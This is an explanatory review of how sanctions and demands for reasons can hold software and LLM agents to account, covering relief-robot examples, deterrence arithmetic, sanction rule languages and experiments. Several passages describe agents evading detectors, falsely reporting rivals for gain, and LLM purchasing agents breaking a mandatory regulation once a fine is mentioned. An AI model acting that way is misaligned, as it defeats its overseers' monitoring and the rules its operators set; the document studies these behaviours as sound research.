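# Holding artificial agents accountable: sanctions and the requirement to give reasons

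## What it means to hold an agent to account

Accountability is an arrangement in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, which can question the explanation, judge the conduct and impose consequences. Political scientists and lawyers developed the idea for governments, officials and firms. Researchers on autonomous software have since adopted it, because programs now carry out tasks for people and other programs without anyone approving each step, and a program can fail those who rely on it much as a contractor can.

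Suppose that, after an earthquake, a software agent steering a ground robot has taken on the delivery of supplies to a cut-off district, and the supplies do not arrive. Whoever was counting on them, whether a human coordinator or another program, can fine the agent or ask it why. A fine may give the agent a reason to do better next time, if the loss affects its choices, but it does not reveal why the delivery failed. Asking may reveal the cause, but the agent loses little by answering, and its answer may be wrong. This example simplifies an invented scenario in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), which also includes rescue robots, debris clearers and mapping drones.

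### The parties and the rules between them

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. Many recent agents are LLM agents, in which a large language model connected to tools produces the decisions. A multi-agent system is made up of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another, and it can include people. The relief operation is a multi-agent system. It is also an open system, meaning that agents built by different parties, with different goals, may enter and leave. Cranefield and Oren's machines come from a range of countries. The battery check on one donated drone takes no account of temperature, probably because the drone came from somewhere warm, so the drone falls from the sky in cold weather. The designer of a closed system can decide in advance who reports what to whom, but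 the participants in an open system may answer to different organisations, and there may be no one who knows how all of them work internally.

Norms hold such a group together. A norm is a rule of the group about what an agent must, may or must not do, and the agent must be able to break it. If the software cannot break the rule, there is nothing to hold it to account for. A sanction is a consequence that others attach to an agent's conduct because of a norm. The word also covers rewards, but here it means a penalty unless the text indicates otherwise. An account is an agent's report of what it did and why. The account-giver is the agent that must answer for its conduct, and the account-taker is the party entitled to demand the answer and judge it. Political scientists usually call them the actor and the forum.

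A missed delivery can be a failed task, a broken norm, or both, and the difference affects what the account-taker may do about it. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, use "accountable" in a narrow sense for an agent that fails to do a task it was given and could have done. In their example, which is close to the one above, a vehicle carrying goods misses a deadline it could have met. They call an agent "sanctionable" when it violates a norm it could have complied with and the penalty is known. Under these definitions, the delivery agent owes an explanation simply because it had the job, but it can be fined only if there is a rule about late deliveries.

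Blame also depends on what information the agent had. A car that enters a crossing and causes a crash is responsible because it could have stopped, but it may not be to blame if it had no means of judging the other car's speed. For Yazdanpanah and colleagues, an agent can be sanctioned only if it is to blame. So before anyone can justly fine the delivery agent, they have to find out whether it could have delivered and what information it had at the time. The agent's account is one way to find out, though an independent record of events might also be enough.

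### Information, debate, judgment

Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, found that scholars disagree about the meaning of accountability less than is often claimed. The review covered 210 articles from 40 journals in six disciplines. Only 53 per cent of the articles formally defined accountability, but about three quarters of those definitions shared a core. In these definitions, accountability means giving answers to someone with a legitimate claim on one's work. It holds between parties, one of which does something for the other, it concerns past conduct, and it has three phases.

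In the information phase, the account-giver reports on its conduct. In the debate phase, the account-taker assesses the report and asks for more information, and the account-giver answers and, if necessary, defends its conduct. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether to use the sanctions available to it.

Cranefield and Oren's scenario includes all of them. The coordinator asks the delivery robot for an account, and the robot submits its path plan. When asked why it did not take the direct route, it replies that a rescue robot was in the way. The coordinator asks the rescue robot, learns that it was on an urgent rescue, and accepts this. The delivery robot explains that it was delayed further because its detour ran into an obstacle that was on no map. The coordinator then asks why it did not request a special mapping flight. The robot answers that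 its norm allowed such requests only for important missions, and only once the map had reached a certain age. Its mission was important enough, but the map was too recent. In its judgment, the coordinator changes the norm so that robots may request a flight sooner and sends an aerial drone with the supplies, without imposing a fine.

The robots in this fictional example answer honestly and to the point because the writers made them do so, but the example still shows why a debate phase exists. From the path plan alone, the coordinator would have learned that the robot took a roundabout route, but nothing about the norm that kept it from looking ahead.

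Agents give reasons in the information and debate phases, and sanctions belong to the judgment phase. This division is not strict, because Schillemans already lets the account-taker pass judgment on conduct during the debate, and a sanction can also enforce the duty to answer. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) says penalties can follow either an adverse judgment or a refusal to respond. He also reports the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's stricter view that the only penalty that belongs to accountability is the one for failing to answer properly. If Lindberg is right, the coordinator may fine the delivery agent for failing to answer properly as part of holding it to account, but a fine for the missing supplies would be something else, perhaps ordinary enforcement.

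Somebody also has to decide that a failure is worth an inquiry. Cranefield and Oren point out that if a taxi driver says the trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes and it takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, although 20 was possible. Conduct justifies a complaint only if it falls below a standard, not merely short of the best achievable. At 31 minutes the passenger may ask for an explanation, but asking takes time and effort, and is seldom worthwhile unless the delay made the passenger miss a flight.

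Judgment can also end without punishment. A remedy is a measure that repairs a harm or prevents its repetition, whether or not anyone is sanctioned. For example, a contractor who followed every safety regulation may have no case to answer after an accident, but a tribunal may still recommend further safety measures. The drone with the supplies is a remedy that repairs harm, and the changed norm is one that prevents its repetition.

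### Soft and hard accountability

Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, treats accountability as a matter of degree. In his scheme, as Cranefield and Oren describe it, an institution that only gives access to information it already holds has "opaque" transparency. It becomes accountable, in a soft sense, once outsiders can demand explanations, which bring out new information about its conduct and make its transparency "clear". Accountability is hard when sanctions or compensation can follow. For example, a delivery agent that only publishes its position log has opaque transparency. If it must tell the coordinator why it turned off the road, it is softly accountable. If the coordinator can also dock its payment or make it compensate the district, it is accountable in the hard sense.

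Fox, writing about human institutions, doubted that openness is enough because exposure works through shame, and the shameless may be immune to it. A program would be literally shameless if nothing in its design responded to exposure.

Others apply the word only to hard accountability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, argues that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Kun writes more bluntly, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." But Bovens immediately loosens his condition. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but is still good at obtaining redress, so instead of "sanctions" he writes that the actor "may face consequences", and he includes bad publicity and a damaged career among them. Some of what Fox would call soft accountability therefore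 meets Bovens's broader condition, at least for people and organisations with a reputation to lose.

Fox's vocabulary is more useful than Bovens's for artificial agents because it includes a term for an agent that can give reasons but that nobody can punish. We need to be able to describe that case before deciding whether it is good enough. Bovens's argument is still a warning about it, since an agent may have no incentive to give good answers if nothing happens as a result of them.

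Accountability differs from responsibility, transparency and traceability. Responsibility concerns who had a duty to bring something about, or whose conduct led to it. One can be responsible without owing anyone an account. Cranefield and Oren borrow the example of a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and so has a part in their later marriage. Transparency makes information available but, as Bovens notes, does not require any particular party to scrutinise it. Traceability means that there is a record, or trace, of what the agent observed, which options it had, how it reasoned and what it did. The trace provides the material for an account, but a human coordinator who asked "why?" and received the whole trace would usually still not understand why the agent acted as it did.

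People also use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) distinguishes this use, accountability as a virtue (open, fair, responsive conduct), from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which one party can call another to account afterwards. A well-behaved delivery agent might have the virtue without being subject to any mechanism. The mechanism is what matters when deciding whether to fine an agent or ask it for reasons, and we can also check whether it exists.

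### Control and learning

Bovens found three purposes of public accountability in the literature. It lets citizens monitor and control government, prevents concentrations of power, and helps public bodies learn. In *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos applied this list to software. They kept control and learning but dropped the concern with power, on the parenthetical assumption that the agents are not power-seeking. That assumption seems fair for a delivery robot, but a designer would have to defend it for more capable systems.

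Control works mainly through anticipation. An agent that expects questions and perhaps a penalty after a failure has reason to prioritize the tasks it must answer for and devote more resources to them. Cranefield and Oren add that accountability also protects the account-giver, which can point to circumstances outside its control. Learning occurred when the coordinator discovered the norm about old maps and changed it for every robot. Other agents in a similar position can also learn from a public inquiry what the group expects of them.

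Bovens treats sanctions as a means of learning as well as control, so learning does not depend on reasons alone. In the passage that Cranefield and Oren quote, he says that officials look for better ways of working partly because of the threat of sanctions. There is less evidence for the learning purpose than its place on the list suggests. Schillemans had co-written a paper with Bovens that presented learning as one of three important debates in the field. When he later reviewed the articles systematically, he found that very few dealt with learning explicitly, and that his own group had written some of those. He withdrew the claim about the literature, but not the idea that accountability can serve learning.

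The lessons drawn can also be wrong. In the relief scenario, the coordinator also orders the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance, and several stop working a few days later. The coordinator's supervisor then opens an inquiry, and the human who had been the account-taker has to explain why nobody consulted a technician.

People who expect to answer for their conduct are known to grow more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren attribute this drawback of accountability to human psychology and expect that rational agents designed to reason about accountability will avoid it. That is doubtful, because an agent that weighs possible fines when choosing its plans has a rational motive to avoid a bold plan that might fail, even where that plan would be better for everyone else.

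### The agent, or the company behind it

Most discussion of accountable AI is about holding people to account. If a bank's loan program treats applicants unfairly, for example, a regulator questions the bank or the developer. Kun describes accountability for AI largely in this form. A suitable forum questions a responsible party about the AI, passes judgment and applies sanctions, and in the long run the developers improve the product, perhaps in the next release. The AI is the subject of the inquiry but does not take part in it.

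An accountable agent would itself take part in the process, and Cranefield and colleagues list what it would need to do so. It must recognise when others have expectations of it, including the expectation that it will answer. It must also keep enough information about its past decisions to answer later questions, sustain an argument over several turns, and be able to change its own plans or norms as a result. Cranefield and Oren would add the opposite role, in which an agent demands accounts from others and judges them.

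Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue against always going to the company instead of the agent. An autonomous vehicle, they say, does not act on direct instructions, so a judge cannot just apply the old maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. This shows that the owner did not choose the particular manoeuvre, but not that a vehicle can bear a consequence or that the owner should go free. There is a more practical reason in open systems, where the party waiting for the supplies may itself be a program that has to decide within minutes whether to wait or send for help elsewhere. The agent on the road is the one with the trace.

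The question here is therefore about the agent itself. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, is relevant where it answers in the agent's place. In practice, it is easy to confuse the agent's accountability with the operator's. If the coordinator fines the delivery agent, and the carrier that runs the agent pays the fine and has its engineers rewrite the software, then the carrier has answered for the failure. The sanction would have worked on the agent only if the prospect of the fine had influenced the agent's own choice of what to do.

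## How a sanction works on a software agent

A fine influences the delivery agent's choice only if the agent has reason to expect that somebody will notice a failure, trace it to the right vehicle and make it pay. So a sanction depends on work by other parties. In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) divide this work among five capabilities. One program may combine them, or several may share them. A Detector notices conduct that a norm covers. An Evaluator decides whether to react and how, and an Executor carries out the decision. A Controller records the sanction and watches what follows, and a Legislator revises the norms and penalties. All of them draw on two stores of information. "De Jure" holds the norms and the sanctions linked to them, while "De Facto" holds the record of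 what agents did and which sanctions followed. The two can differ, for example when the rules provide for a fine that nobody imposes.

### Blocking a breach or punishing it

A designer can avoid most of this work by making the breach impossible, which researchers call regimentation. Under the alternative, regulation, agents can break the norm and others may react. In a traffic example from *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019), the city can close a road, or leave it open and fine the cars that enter. For software, regimentation may mean intercepting an agent's messages or controlling its internal states. Nardin and colleagues object that interception violates the agents' autonomy and that controlling internal states violates their heterogeneity. Such control is also hard in an open system, because the coordinator of a relief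 operation cannot reprogram a robot that somebody else owns.

Regimentation requires no fines and no knowledge of what the agents want, but its designers must separate good conduct from bad in advance. *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright, 2011) illustrates this difficulty with copyright. A publisher cannot tell beforehand which buyer of a digital work is a pirate, so technical locks restrict everyone, including people whose copying the law permits. Publishers of printed books instead leave copying possible and sue people who do it on a large scale. In the relief operation, a locked gate would keep delivery robots off a road reserved for ambulances, but it would also stop a robot carrying oxygen to the hospital.

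Chopra and Singh argue in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* that only social means, namely sanctions, can enforce a prohibition. This is convincing for their example of an employee who must not reveal confidential information, since no program can stop a person from talking. The argument is weaker for a software agent whose messages all pass through a gateway controlled by someone else, because the gateway could block a prohibited message.

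According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), classic multi-agent systems had monitors that fined or excluded violators, whereas enforcement among LLM agents relies more on guidance before the agent acts. Training biases the model against producing harmful or uncooperative text, and the model may reject an action after comparing it with its instructions. Unlike regimentation, these measures leave the model able to produce a forbidden action, so designers must still decide how to respond when it does.

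### From the breach to the penalty

Suppose the relief operation has a norm that every carrier must deliver by noon or send word that it cannot. The Detector has to establish that noon has passed without supplies or a message, and that the norm applied to this carrier. A missing delivery is easy to notice because people are waiting for it, but a skipped battery check is harder to spot, since a robot that skips it and gets home safely looks just like one that did it. Nardin and colleagues say that a Detector usually sees only part of what happens because the system is large and complex, some communication is confidential, and it may be impossible to identify who performed an action.

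Identifying the responsible agent is a distinct step, although their model has no separate capability for it. Their running example, an electricity market, shows how this step can go wrong. Human error at a power company interrupts the supply, so the brokers who resell its power fail to supply their customers. Customers deal only with their broker, so they may sue it, warn others about it or switch to a competitor, even though the power company made the mistake. The broker would like to put pressure on the power company, but it cannot switch because no other company in the region is large enough to supply it. A regulator can examine both parties. It can fine the power company between 1 and 5 per cent of its monthly profit, or bar the broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days.

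Agents may have a motive to accuse the wrong party. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), LLM agents compete for a limited total reward and can report one another. The simplest mechanism removes any agent that another reports, so an agent could gain by reporting an innocent rival. The paper also explores more robust mechanisms.

Once the Evaluator knows who broke the norm, it still has to decide whether to react. In the electricity market, three neighbours with solar panels agree to sell their spare power together, because the broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and only 2 cents for less. Mary's panel fails because she did not follow the manufacturer's servicing advice, and they all get the lower price. John has had good experiences with her, so he does not sanction her. Joseph has no experience of her, so he looks at what others usually do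 in such cases and tells people that she is unreliable. Nardin and colleagues want agents to be free to choose whether and how to react, and they criticise earlier systems in which each breach automatically triggered a fixed penalty. The drawback is that an agent considering a breach cannot work out in advance what John or Joseph will do, as it could with a fixed penalty.

To help the Evaluator choose, Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions along six dimensions. The examples here apply them to the delivery agent.

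| Dimension | Alternatives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punish, reward, incapacitate, guide or enable | A fine punishes; a week without new jobs incapacitates; advice on planning routes guides |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | The coordinator imposes a fine under the rules; another robot refuses to cooperate |
| Locus | Self-directed or other-directed | The coordinator lowers its own trust in the carrier; it sends the carrier a fine |
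| Mode | Direct or indirect | A fine takes effect at once; a bad report costs the carrier jobs later |
| Polarity | Negative or positive | A fine; a bonus |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable to the target | The carrier receives a fine; it never learns that the coordinator trusts it less |

Locus depends on who receives the sanction, not on whose conduct it concerns, so the coordinator's loss of trust in the carrier counts as self-directed. Nardin and colleagues are not always consistent in their classification, since they class guilt as unnoticeable to its target in one place and self-blame as noticeable in another. Discernability is still worth tracking. An undisclosed loss of trust protects the coordinator from another bad delivery and avoids retaliation, but the carrier can hardly connect it with the delivery that caused it, and so will learn little from it.

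The Executor then needs the power to impose the sanction the Evaluator has chosen. Only some agents can take another agent's money, although any agent can refuse to deal with another. Chopra and Singh note that an organisation that exists only in software usually lacks coercive power, so it cancels the offender's membership or passes the complaint to a wider organisation. Enforcement can also take more time or cause more harm than it is worth. Nardin and colleagues observe that legal action may take so long that a customer with a good case decides not to sue. If the coordinator bars its only available carrier, the sanction harms the people waiting for supplies.

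Finally, the Controller checks whether the sanction worked. Joseph watches whether his warning has kept others from partnering with Mary, and if it has, he values that kind of sanction more highly. He is therefore measuring whether the sanction hurt her. To find out whether it led her to comply, he would have to check whether she now has her panel serviced, which is harder to observe once nobody works with her.

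### What the penalty changes in the agent

The effect of a sanction depends on how the agent makes its decisions. The simplest case is a planner that weighs possible losses. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Fagundes and co-workers developed from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. The planner compares the expected value of keeping a norm with that of breaking it, taking into account the loss from a violation and the probability of detection.

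Suppose the delivery agent is such a planner and has already received its payment. Doing the job properly costs it 4 units of effort, in the same units as the fine, and always succeeds. (A later section deals with failures that are nobody's fault.) Idling costs nothing but always leads to a failure, which the coordinator notices with probability 0.5. If it notices, it imposes a fine F. The agent therefore loses 4 by working and 0.5 × F on average by idling. It works if 0.5 × F is greater than 4, so the fine must exceed 8. At 6, idling costs only 3 on average and the agent idles. At 10, idling costs 5 and the agent works. In general, if c is what the agent saves by breaking the norm and p is the probability that it will have to pay, the fine deters it when

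F > c / p.

This is the deterrence condition. It assumes that the agent cares about average results and not about risk as such.

Every weak step in the process raises the required fine. Suppose the coordinator notices half of the failures, traces 80 per cent of those to the right carrier, and collects 90 per cent of the fines. Then p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.36, and the fine must exceed about 11.1. The agent uses its own estimate of p in its calculation, so a fine of 10 will not deter an agent that believes the coordinator notices only one failure in five.

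Fining the wrong agent also reduces the benefit of obeying. Suppose the coordinator sometimes confuses carriers, so that an agent that did its job still has a 0.1 probability of a fine, against 0.5 for one that idled. An agent that works now loses 4 + 0.1 × F on average, and one that idles loses 0.5 × F, so the fine F has to exceed 4 / 0.4 = 10. If both probabilities were 0.5, no fine of any size would give the agent a reason to work.

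In theory, the coordinator could save on monitoring by raising the fine. If it noticed only one failure in ten, a fine above 40 would deter the agent as much as a fine above 8 does now. But this works only if the agent has that much to lose. If the agent has only 6, the coordinator has to notice more than two thirds of the failures, and it pays for that monitoring whether or not anyone breaks the norm.

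A learning agent need not do this calculation in advance. It adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards its earlier actions brought, and a fine lowers the reward. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes such penalties for learning agents when a monitor detects patterns of collusion. With a fine of 10, our agent would lose 4 each time it worked and an average of 5 each time it idled. But it can learn this only by idling, and there is a one in eight chance that its first three attempts will go unnoticed. If it draws conclusions from so few trials, it may settle on idling, whereas a planner that knew the numbers would never have broken the norm.

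The penalty must also arrive while the agent is still learning, and the learning method must be able to connect it with the breach. A fine that appears only in the operator's accounts, or arrives after training has ended, does not change the agent's behaviour. An agent may also learn to avoid being caught by the Detector instead of learning to follow the norm. For example, if the coordinator notices missing supplies by day but not at night, fines make idling less rewarding only by day.

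The weights of an LLM agent's model usually stay fixed while the agent works, so a fine does not train it. The penalty can reach the model as text, either as a warning in the prompt before any breach or as a later message that the agent has lost something. Only experiments can establish whether this text changes the agent's next decision. The deterrence condition describes what an agent that minimised its costs would do, but an LLM agent may respond to the threat quite differently. Once the text has left the context, the penalty stops affecting the model unless some form of memory brings the text back.

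Removing an agent's access works however the model interprets the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* lists several sanctions for LLM agents: rejecting a collusive output, making the model generate it again under stricter constraints, restricting what the agent can do, and excluding it from the network, with harsher measures after repeated breaches. An agent without access to the dispatch system cannot take another job and neglect it. Nardin and colleagues would call this incapacitation, which, unlike regimentation, makes the breach impossible only for a limited period.

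The threat of exclusion can also deter, though its strength varies over time. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, an agent that has been removed receives zero reward from then on, so it loses whatever it would still have earned. Suppose the delivery agent expects a net reward of 2 from each later job. With the same 0.5 chance of discovery, an agent that weighs gains against losses will be deterred from idling only if more than four jobs lie ahead, and the threat has no effect on its last job.

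### Punishment without an account

The deterrence condition does not require the agent to explain itself. Feigenbaum and colleagues, who work on computer security, define accountability on this basis. In their definition, an entity is accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is a non-zero probability that it is, or could be, punished. They leave open whether the threshold should be higher, for example one half. The punishment need not happen. If the police overlook minor crimes during a long investigation to avoid revealing their surveillance, the people who commit those crimes are still accountable, because the police could have acted.

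They define punishment as an outcome that leaves the violator worse off than it would have been without the violation. To test this, they compare the violator's prospects in the actual sequence of events with its prospects in the same sequence without the violation and everything it caused. The comparison leaves out luck. If an idle delivery robot is fined but happens to receive an unrelated bonus, the fine can be smaller than the bonus and still count as punishment. If hail damages the robot, that is not punishment. When somebody imposes the penalty, they must also do so partly because the policy was violated.

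Under this definition, a sanction can punish the delivery agent without deterring it. A fine of 3 is not a punishment, because the agent saved 4 by idling and is still better off. A fine of 5 is a punishment, because an agent that pays it is worse off by 1 than if it had worked. But the coordinator misses half of the failures, so the average fine for idling is only 2.5, less than the 4 the agent saves. The fine therefore does not deter idling, even though the agent is accountable in Feigenbaum and colleagues' sense.

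Differences between agents widen the gap. In one of their examples, most agents would lose 1 by breaking the rule, while a minority would gain. If the minority is one in ten, violators are worse off on average as long as each of them in the minority gains less than 9, so the violation counts as punished. But each agent knows before it acts whether it would gain, and those that would gain will break the rule. The designer, who knows only the average, may think the penalty is enough.

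The definition also covers violations that nobody notices. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it. Suppose the rules require truthful bids and an agent bids 14 for something worth 10 to it. If a rival bids 12, the agent wins and pays 12, a loss of 2. Averaged over all possible rival bids, the agent does worse than if it had bid truthfully. Feigenbaum and colleagues call this automatic punishment, although nobody knows that anyone lied. Nardin and colleagues would not call it a sanction, because the loss follows from the auction's design and not from anyone's reaction.

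One reason for such a broad definition is to allow accountability without identification. Feigenbaum and colleagues cite a proposal for email in which unknown senders attach a link worth a dollar. A recipient who considers the message spam can click the link to make the sender give the dollar to charity, without needing to know who the sender is. They also discuss DISSENT, a protocol for anonymous group messages, which guarantees that if participants disrupt it, at least one of them will be identified. If four agents disrupt it together and the protocol exposes only one of them at random, each faces a one-in-four risk of exposure, so the penalty has to be four times the gain from disruption to deter them.

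Of the three phases of accountability in politics (report, debate and consequences), this definition keeps only the consequences. In the auction, it does not require a judge. Feigenbaum and colleagues concede that "accountability" connotes answerability, and say their framework would be just as useful under the name "deterrability". That name would be better here, because an agent that cannot explain anything can still satisfy the definition.

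### Writing sanctions into agent programs

A programmer who wants agents to impose sanctions has to write the penalties in a form that software can process. Some earlier languages represented a sanction as an obligation, and one made it a fixed part of the norm. Yan and colleagues' language, NPL(s), separates sanctions from norms. Each norm refers to one or more sanction rules, and each rule can have its own condition, so the penalty can depend on the circumstances of the breach.

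In their example, an agent called alice has 3 seconds to bring about a certain state once a measured value exceeds 5. The value rises to 20 and alice misses the deadline. This breach triggers a sanction rule that applies unless alice is in an emergency. There is no emergency, so the interpreter (the program that processes the norms) records a fine of 20. That record and a separately stored multiplier of 10 activate a second norm, which gives an agent called bob 2 seconds to charge alice 200. If bob fails, the interpreter records a further sanction, bob's removal from the system.

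Until bob acts, alice has lost nothing. Yan and colleagues point out that the interpreter only computes that a sanction is due. Another agent may have to impose it, or the environment may do so, as with the automatic fine for a driver who crosses a red light. Their example assumes that the environment can remove bob. Otherwise the system would need another agent to remove bob, and perhaps one more to penalise that agent for failing to do so. The deterrence condition applies to enforcers too. If collecting the fine costs bob 1 and others notice half of its failures to collect, the penalty for each failure they notice must exceed 2.

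Yan and colleagues also programmed a case study based on a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt and other liquids. One agent estimates the flow through a valve, a second runs the filling station, and a third assigns the orders. The second agent forms an opinion of the valve agent from experience. If that opinion falls below a threshold, the second agent makes the valve agent adjust its estimate. After three consecutive violations, it orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the agent that assigns the orders stops giving work to the filling station or calls a human to repair it.

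Yan and colleagues describe all of these measures as punishments with negative polarity, but cleaning a clogged valve is a remedy. It would help even if the valve agent were indifferent to penalties, so better filling at the plant would not prove that the agents had responded to sanctions. The implementation also omits the Controller and the Legislator and assumes that Executors obey. The case study therefore shows how to program detection, evaluation and execution, but not how to handle a reluctant agent such as bob. Tests in the real plant were still to come.

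### Changing the size of a sanction at runtime

A fine of 9 deters an agent whose effort costs 4 but not one whose effort costs 5, and the designer of an open system seldom knows these costs. Nardin and colleagues describe a scheme by Cardoso and Oliveira in which a central authority raises fines when violations exceed a threshold and lowers them when violations fall below it. The authority does not need to know the agents' preferences, but the scheme assumes that fewer violations are better.

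Dell'Anna and colleagues ask whether obedience serves the system's goals. They give each type of agent a budget, the most it will pay to break a norm. Their monitors catch every violation (p = 1), so a sanction deters an agent when it exceeds that agent's budget. In one example, 60 per cent of the agents have a budget of 2, 30 per cent a budget of 3, and 10 per cent will pay nothing. A fine of 2 leaves up to 90 per cent with a reason to break the norm, a fine of 3 leaves 30 per cent, and a fine of 4 leaves none. The actual violation rate may be lower, because even a driver willing to pay the fine cannot speed in a traffic jam.

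The method was tested on a simulated ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without an obstacle. The city's goals are short trips and few stationary cars. A Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, is used to estimate from the traffic how much obeying the speed limit helps meet these goals in each situation. When the goals are not met often enough, the system changes the fine. One strategy, "synergy", picks the nearest untried fine that should move the violation rate in the helpful direction. The other, "sensitivity", also estimates how far the rate has to move and picks the fine whose predicted effect is closest to that change.

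Each of the four traffic situations had four possible fines, which made 256 combinations to search. The sensitivity strategy needed 4.98 steps on average to find a good combination, compared with 92.39 for three search methods that did not use what the network had learned. One very slow method accounts for much of that difference, but the fastest of the three still needed 31.48 steps.

Complete obedience was not always best. With a limit of only 3 metres per second and mostly cautious drivers, the best combinations left some drivers breaking the limit in at least three of the four situations. In such a case, changing the norm may be better than changing the fine. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues revise prohibitions that have conditions and deadlines, again using data from the running system.

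The ring-road method relies on perfect monitors and on knowing the share of drivers with each budget. If the monitors missed half of the speeding cars, a driver with a budget of 2 who decided by the expected fine would keep speeding until the fine exceeded 4. The network would also learn from records that counted half of the violations as obedience.

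## What experiments with sanctions among artificial agents have found

In Dell'Anna and colleagues' ring road simulation, programmers built the response to fines into the drivers, so it cannot show that artificial agents respond to fines. Testing this requires agents whose reaction nobody has programmed and a comparison group that faces no sanction.

Experiments with sanctions need to separate effects that usually occur together. A fine costs the agent something, but it also signals that a rule exists and that someone enforces it. With LLM agents, the text announcing a fine can also change the output, whether or not there is any actual cost or rule.

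### Agents designed to learn from sanctions

In rule-based agents, the programmer decides which of these effects matters. A planner that multiplies the penalty by the probability of detection responds only to the penalty's size and likelihood. EMIL-A, an agent architecture that Yan and colleagues review, recognises norms and keeps updating the salience of each one, meaning how prominent it seems within the agent's group. Stating the norm alongside a penalty could influence such an agent by raising the norm's salience, even if the fine were trivial, whereas the planner would ignore the statement. The results of a simulation that compared penalties with and without explanations would therefore mostly reflect the chosen architecture.

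Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents that could observe every sanction in their group but otherwise learned separately. Each agent had a classifier, a component that learned from these sanctions to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish in line with the group. Social norms emerged in systems containing these agents, and the researchers examined when such norms benefited the group.

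An agent of this kind learns from sanctions as well as trying to avoid them. It can find out what the group punishes from the penalties others suffer, without breaking a rule itself. But the designers built in the motivation to punish in line with the majority, so the experiment does not show that penalties alone would have produced norms among agents without that motivation.

The LLM agents in more recent experiments have no such component. Their dispositions come from training, and the experimenters describe the sanction in words.

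### Threats that nobody carries out

In the simplest experiments, researchers threaten agents with a punishment and observe their next decision. *Law in Silico* (2025) used LLM agents to simulate members of a society who could commit offences such as shoplifting. It varied what the agents read about the legal consequences, from a remark that people rarely get in trouble to the prospect of several years in prison. Crime rates rose sharply when the agents read that there were no consequences and fell as the stated punishment became more severe. When the description was "serious consequences likely", no agent committed a crime in any of the three scenarios.

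The agents were playing people, so what looks like deterrence may be imitation. A model trained on many accounts of how people react to the threat of prison can reproduce that reaction without treating prison as a harm to itself. The wording also combined severity with likelihood, so it is unclear which mattered.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models a more ordinary role, as a company's purchasing assistant. Each was told to keep costs down and deliveries prompt, and had to choose one of five vendors for toner cartridges. A state regulation on purchases over $1,000 favoured vendors with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, and the uncertified vendors also offered better quality and faster delivery.

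The researchers varied both the wording of the rule and the fine. The regulation either required certified vendors or made certification "not mandatory", although uncertified vendors might cost the company extra. The prompt either left out fines or described one of three: $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, $4,800 with a "possible" one, or $7,200 with a "likely" one.

Breaking the rule saves $2,400. By the deterrence condition, a fine of $2,400 cannot deter an agent that minimises expected cost unless the company is certain to pay it. A fine of $7,200 deters such an agent if the chance of paying is more than one in three. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model chose a certified vendor, for the seven models whose compliance fell when the researchers added the small fine to the mandatory rule.

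| Model | Mandatory rule, no fine | Mandatory rule, small fine | Optional rule, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96 | 84 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 91 |

The other five models complied every time under the mandatory rule, with or without the small fine. This comparison therefore does not support Okamoto and colleagues' claim that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in all the models they tested. Average compliance across the twelve models fell from about 98 to 84 per cent, mostly because of Gemini and Gemma.

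Still, the threat of punishment made some models less likely to obey. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study by the economists Gneezy and Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after daycares began fining them for it, apparently because they took the fine as a price. An agent that only minimised costs would have broken the mandatory rule when there was no fine. The near-perfect compliance in that condition must therefore come from the stated rule or from a general tendency to follow instructions.

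A cost calculation also doesn't explain Gemini's behaviour when the fine was large. If Gemini had broken the mandatory rule because a small and unlikely fine was worth risking, it should have complied when the fine was three times the saving and an audit was likely. It complied in only 18 per cent of those trials, presumably because the prompt also described certification as optional. Mistral's behaviour fits deterrence better, since it complied every time under the large fine even though certification was optional.

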